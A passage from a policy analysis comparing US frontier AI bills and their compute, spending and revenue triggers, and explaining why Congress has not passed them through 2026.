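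A spending trigger is also hard to define. The sample clause counts only work aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could argue that some of its projects aim lower. American officials would also struggle to check a Chinese developer's accounts, though they would have similar trouble checking its training compute.

Ball's draft applies the idea by requiring a developer that spends $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months, a third of the yearly rate in the paper's example, to publish a safety and security framework. The framework must state which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what would make it stop training or withhold a model. The draft has no compute threshold and does not require a licence or official approval of the framework, unlike the Center for AI Policy's rewrite of the same year,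 which used the $1 billion figure for an exemption from its permit system.

Ball's draft sets a lenient deadline. A company that newly reaches the spending threshold has 120 days to publish its framework, counted from when the spending first appears in its audited accounts. It could spend $1 billion in the spring, release its model in the summer and not have to publish a framework until the middle of the following year.

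### Compute and money together

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To count as a frontier developer, a company must also have more than $50 million in gross revenue, a condition that the state laws lack, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely follows those laws, and California's sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

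Frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A licensed private body called an independent verification organization would check whether the company was complying and whether its precautions were adequate. The first check would take place within a year of enactment, with another every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

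Obernolte introduced a reworked version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has three tiers, and each adds its own duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Conditions | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
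| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Registration, a published risk framework, a yearly audit, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

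The spending condition for a large developer matches the amount and period in Ball's draft. In its announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as tying coverage to substantial AI research investments and sparing smaller innovators red tape. That is true of the upper two tiers, but coverage in the lowest tier depends only on compute.

A large developer's outside auditor reports each year on whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every time, provided it met the government's minimum requirements. The outside verification organization judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The June draft would have applied that harder test to every large developer, but the July bill limits it to companies with at least $10 billion in spending.

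The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives also settles some disputes about measuring compute. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, whereas S. 2938 leaves what counts open to interpretation. The House text misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, treats it as 10^26, the only reading that makes sense.

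Because earlier training counts, a small firm that fine-tuned someone else's covered model could become a frontier developer, as it could under the two Senate bills. But it would only have to publish a report and give notice of incidents, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

The bill also partly closes the distillation gap in S. 5616. A large enough company would have to report on the risks of using an in-house teacher model. But the company's risk framework would only have to cover frontier models, so it could still release a small model distilled from the teacher without including that model in the framework.

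### Three difficult cases

Most companies that train the largest models are also rich, and nearly any of these triggers except use would cover them. The triggers differ more in how they treat unusual developers. Take three of them:

- a year-old start-up with no revenue that has spent $400 million and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations;
- a company with $30 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years, whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations;
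- a small developer that has spent $100 million and built a model close to the frontier with 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3, and has two million American users.

| Trigger | Start-up with a large model | Rich company with a small model | Cheap but capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (S. 2938) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Use (S. 3312) | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses |
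| Users (House bill of 2023) | Covered once it has enough users | Covered once it has enough users | Covered |
| Spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan's example) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Compute and revenue (Great American AI Act) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute, then revenue and spending (FRONTIER Act, July) | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |

The Great American AI Act covers none of the three because it applies only to developers that meet both of its conditions. Its revenue floor is hard to defend. A lack of sales doesn't make a start-up's model safer, and a company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can afford to write a report about it. The July bill was right to drop the floor from its lowest tier.

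The failure to cover a rich company with a small model is probably the least serious of these gaps. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI is likely to train a model above 10^26 operations before long, and the FRONTIER Act would then cover it. But a company that deliberately stayed just below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, even if it spent $12 billion.

A laboratory that raises billions and sells nothing is a more worrying case. Even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations, the July bill would place it in the lowest tier, because both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. The public report is due only when a developer releases a model, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself would only have to notify the government of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of its weights or a loss of control. Anyone who fears that the greatest danger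 will arise inside a company before release should want the upper tiers to depend on spending alone, as they do in Ball's draft.

Lawmakers could also join the conditions with "or", an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. A law that applied to anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion in a year would cover both the start-up and the rich company.

It would still miss the cheap model, which only one trigger in the table, the number of users, reliably covers. The 2023 House bill, which used that trigger, would have required the model's developer to publish information but not to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would also cover the cheap model, along with perhaps a hundred others.

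### Approval before release

After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August 2026 for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By December 4, Trahan's revised version of the bill was one of three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim and colleagues. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and an evaluation system for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

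Of these bills, Trahan's revised bill requires the least of the models it covers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to the licence that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 and then postponed. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations for testing.

Beyer, who had asked only for disclosure in 2023, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

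The same draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this power and another to require human oversight could together amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Compute is one of the main inputs, so officials could presumably also limit how much of it a company used. Gladstone AI's example had one legal limit for everyone, but under this draft officials could set a limit after examining a company's models and change it as they learned more. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

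## How far did the proposals get, and why did none advance?

Congress has never voted, in committee or on the floor, on any of the compute-based proposals of 2023 to 2025. The two Senate bills, S. 5616 and S. 2938, reached the Senate Commerce Committee, which held no markup on either. The frameworks, action plans and model laws were never bills, so Congress could not vote on them. Opposition to licences partly explains why none of the proposals advanced. But Congress has also left much milder AI bills without a floor vote, and in September 2026 it did nothing even when the heads of leading AI companies asked for regulation.

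### The legislative record

The U.S. Senate record for S. 5616, the Romney group's bill, lists only its introduction and its referral to committee, both on December 19, 2024. The bill expired fifteen days later. S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, went to the same committee on September 29, 2025, and the U.S. Senate record showed no later action as of June 2026. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that the committee would take no action on AI safety before the November election, and there is no sign of a markup since.

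The committee did vote to report two other AI bills on July 31, 2024. S. 3312 sorted AI systems by use. S. 4178, introduced by Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, covered standards, evaluation tools and research. Many senators at the markup repeatedly raised competition with China, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

Cantwell sent both bills to the full Senate on December 18, 140 days after the vote and one day before the Romney group introduced S. 5616. S. 3312 went onto the Senate's calendar on December 18, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2023) shows no further action on it. The other bill's record ends on the same date, according to Congress Docket's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills expired together with S. 5616.

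| Proposal | Furthest point |
|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, 2023 | Publication |
| Gladstone AI's and ControlAI's plans | Publication |
| Center for AI Policy's texts, 2024 and 2025 | Publication; no member introduced them |
| The Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Publication; the group later wrote S. 5616 |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Referral to committee |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Referral to committee |
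| S. 3312 and S. 4178 (no licence) | Reported to the full Senate; no floor vote |

The bills differed in how many of their sponsors sat on the Senate Commerce Committee. All eight senators behind S. 3312 were members, and the sponsor of S. 4178 chaired the committee. Of the five senators behind S. 5616, only Moran was a member. Hawley and Blumenthal had built their case for AI rules in a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate referred their bill to Commerce, where neither now sits.

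In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the only cosponsor of S. 2938 among the committee's 28 members. In Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Coyle thought that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Six months later, the committee had not taken it up.

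Most AI bills stall without a markup. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from February, includes only one that had become law and a few others that had passed one chamber. The one law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The compute bills would have required much more than most AI bills.

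### What the Senate roadmap and the House task force recommended

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran the Senate's working group on AI with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The Romney group addressed its April 2024 letter to these four senators. The four published their own roadmap on May 15, two days before the Romney group stopped taking comments on its framework.

The roadmap proposes no licence and no threshold. The four senators noted that experts had suggested sorting models by computation, parameter count or use, but asked committees to consider rules based on capabilities instead. They also wanted committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. Their most specific request was at least $32 billion a year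 for AI research and development outside defence.

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats that published its report on December 17, 2024, two days before the Romney group introduced S. 5616. The members recommended that Congress move in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in the fields they already knew. They found little evidence so far for restricting open models, though they wanted the government to keep watching the risks. They did not recommend a licence or a compute threshold.

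Neither document was binding. But party leaders had picked these members to study AI for Congress, and after about a year of work both groups preferred a milder approach than the Romney group did. They reached that view while Biden was still president.

### Was there enough time?

S. 5616 had only fifteen days left in the Congress, too few for a markup and passage by both chambers. The Senate was about to leave for the holidays, and Romney, the lead sponsor, was retiring. He had called the text a starting point and didn't expect it to pass in that time.

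That explains when S. 5616 died, but not what happened before and after. Its sponsors published their framework eight months before they turned it into a bill. Four of the five stayed in the Senate, and any of them could have reintroduced the text in January 2025. Nine months later, two other senators introduced the next Senate bill built on the threshold, and that bill has been in committee for fourteen months. S. 3312 was pending for more than a year and had a place on the calendar, and Republicans had just elected its sponsor, John Thune, as their next majority leader, but it still got no vote.

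### Opposition to licences

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has chaired the Commerce Committee and controlled its markups since January 2025. On September 10, 2025, he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to his committee nineteen days later.

The companies had also moved away from licensing. OpenAI "openly advocated" for licences in 2023, according to a comparison of frontier AI laws in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In May 2025, Sam Altman returned to the Senate and told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous. IBM and critics at the Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute had opposed licences all along.

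Dislike of licences can't be the whole explanation, because S. 2938 doesn't require them and stopped at the same point as S. 5616. Perhaps opponents saw little difference between a licence and compulsory testing, which Coyle had called regulation in all but name.

The objection also weakened over time. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That is more power than S. 2938 would give the Energy Department. Cruz was leading the talks for the Republicans and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota for the Democrats.

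### Lobbying and money

The companies could spend many times more than the groups that wanted compute thresholds. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta reported more than $24 million, though that covered its lobbying on all issues. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation.

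On the other side, the Center for AI Policy published its 2025 model law, and about a week later Green-Lowe wrote that the group would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. A group that short of money can draft a good bill, but it can't visit enough offices, or return often enough, to find a sponsor. The balance changed a little in February 2026, when Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

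These figures show who had more money, but not what effect it had. Outsiders can't look for that effect by comparing committee amendments with what companies asked for, because the Commerce Committee never amended either compute bill.

The evidence from the states is better. New York's frontier AI bill originally required outside evaluations of models, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

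In September 2026, the companies' public position changed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry had to slow down, Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators of both parties still expected nothing to pass. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't even finished a budget. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

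So the companies did not have to be openly hostile for a stalemate to occur. A company can ask for regulation in general while working against any strict version of it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sending to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and in his view it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it was under existing law.

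### The change of administration

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ended the reporting requirement in Biden's order, and Republicans gained control of the White House and both chambers of Congress. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove red tape. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light-touch national law that would preempt them.

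Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing framework and the Romney group's framework became public in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats held the White House and the Senate. The Senate voted on neither idea, so the later change in party control can't explain why they stalled then. Some Republicans also supported strict rules after the change, when Hawley wrote S. 2938 and Blackburn joined him.

The explanation fits 2026 better, because Republican leaders in Congress have mostly waited for the president. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026) reported that in mid-September Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Instead of guardrails, Trump said, the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Two weeks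 later Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, became the main dispute in May 2025. The House passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI could not receive money from a $500 million federal fund. Blackburn, who worried about the clause's effect on Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

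That margin is easy to overinterpret, because senators probably had different reasons for their votes. Cruz voted with the 99 once he had lost. Others may have wanted strong AI rules, disliked Washington overruling the states, or cared about one particular law on children or musicians. They agreed only that Congress shouldn't suspend state laws while offering nothing in their place. Since then, lawmakers who want preemption have had to offer federal rules in exchange.

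Obernolte supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill with preemption. Trahan agreed, and their Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered transparency rules and outside audits in return for a three-year ban on certain state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the federal part was the best anyone had proposed, but that the bill as a whole would do more harm than good.

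Bullock objects to one phrase in the draft, which would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption law uses those words. If they covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Congress would be replacing three state laws with a stronger federal one, and Bullock believes most people working on AI safety would support that or at least stop objecting. But he expects courts to read the phrase more broadly. It might also preempt, for example, a state law requiring developers to describe their training data, and the draft has no federal version of that requirement.

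In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it wants preemption only alongside mandatory federal standards, and only for narrow subjects such as tests for catastrophic risk. On September 16, 2026, ARI and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026).

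The draft under discussion in the Senate that month would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that negotiators also disagreed about how far the safety rules should go. The talks had stopped by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

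Preemption probably made a deal harder in 2026, though nobody has shown that it stopped the talks. It can't explain the earlier failures, because the fight over it began months after S. 5616 expired.

### The same number in state law

California and New York offer the best test of whether the 10^26 threshold was itself the obstacle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

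A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, with the same training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which also uses that threshold, in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in yearly revenue, for the fullest duties | The same as SB 53 |
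| Who has duties | Developers, computing clusters and auditors | Developers | Developers |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Optional; developers disclose whether they used it | Optional; developers disclose whether they used it |

Newsom's signing of SB 53 suggests that model size was not the main reason he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its revenue condition exempts small developers from the most extensive duties, even though his veto message had warned about those developers. An early version directed the state's attorney general to report on dangerous models from small developers and propose a remedy, but legislators removed that provision. SB 53 also imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047, mainly requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious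 incidents.

The RAISE Act changed similarly between the vote and the signature. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Hochul agreed to sign after legislators accepted a version close to California's. The new version lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and kept the 10^26 compute threshold.

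The comparison shows that a law can use this number and pass. It also suggests that the duties mattered more than the number, which is how CSIS reads the pattern. The strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. A high threshold may even have helped. CSIS knew of only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, from two companies, so few developers had a reason to fight. (One of the three is GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI had earlier estimated to be below the threshold.)

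But several things changed between SB 1047 and SB 53 besides the duties. Newsom had commissioned an expert report on frontier AI in the meantime, and the drafters had a year to consult companies. Nobody has tried attaching a heavy duty to a different trigger under the same conditions. Michigan's H.B. 4668 comes closest, because it uses spending instead of compute and requires outside evaluations, but it is far from passing. Illinois recently approved a frontier law that requires outside audits, so a stricter duty doesn't always keep a bill from passing.

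The states' experience also doesn't show that a lighter bill would pass Congress, because Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, while a bill in the US Senate usually needs votes from both parties. S. 3312 and S. 4178 failed there even though neither required a licence or set a compute threshold.

### Washington after Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, reportedly thousands across the main operating systems. The Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security, but after the announcement its officials talked about proving models safe before release, and one compared the idea to government approval of medicines. Trahan wrote that she decided to back the bill with Obernolte because of Mythos.

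The administration then began to control releases itself, without a new law:

- **June 2:** Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies give the government early access to their models. The text expressly rules out a mandatory licence.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access to Fable.
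- **June 26:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- **July 8:** Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.
- **Early August:** Officials reportedly finished the rules for the voluntary programme but did not publish them.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes this in its title. OpenAI did agree to the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but Bullock, who wants federal rules for different reasons, also calls the result de facto licensing.

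The arrangement gives companies less protection than S. 5616 would have. The bill provided for deadlines, stated reasons and an appeal, a process Anthropic did not have in June. Bullock also questions whether the export-control laws, which Congress wrote with other products in mind, authorize the Commerce Department's action. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to add disclosure requirements, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

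Compute played no visible part in any of this. Officials reacted to what Mythos could do and named the models they wanted to restrict. An administration can work that way because it acts after a company announces a model, but a statute has to apply in advance, so its drafters still need some kind of trigger.

### The bills still pending

Lawmakers kept drafting proposals despite executive action. In September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill requiring a way to shut AI systems down, while Bernie Sanders of Vermont had one that would ban superintelligence. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, followed in October with a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*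 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

None of the three main frontier bills proposed by December 4, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving those state laws in place meets the advocacy groups' main demand but denies Republicans such as Obernolte what they had wanted from a deal. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally backed her revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

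The White House has gone ahead without Congress. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Such auditors were central to the Center for AI Policy's 2025 model law and the Great American AI Act.

S. 2938 and the other pending bills will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027. Democrats then take control of both chambers. They will decide what the Commerce Committee marks up, but they will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.
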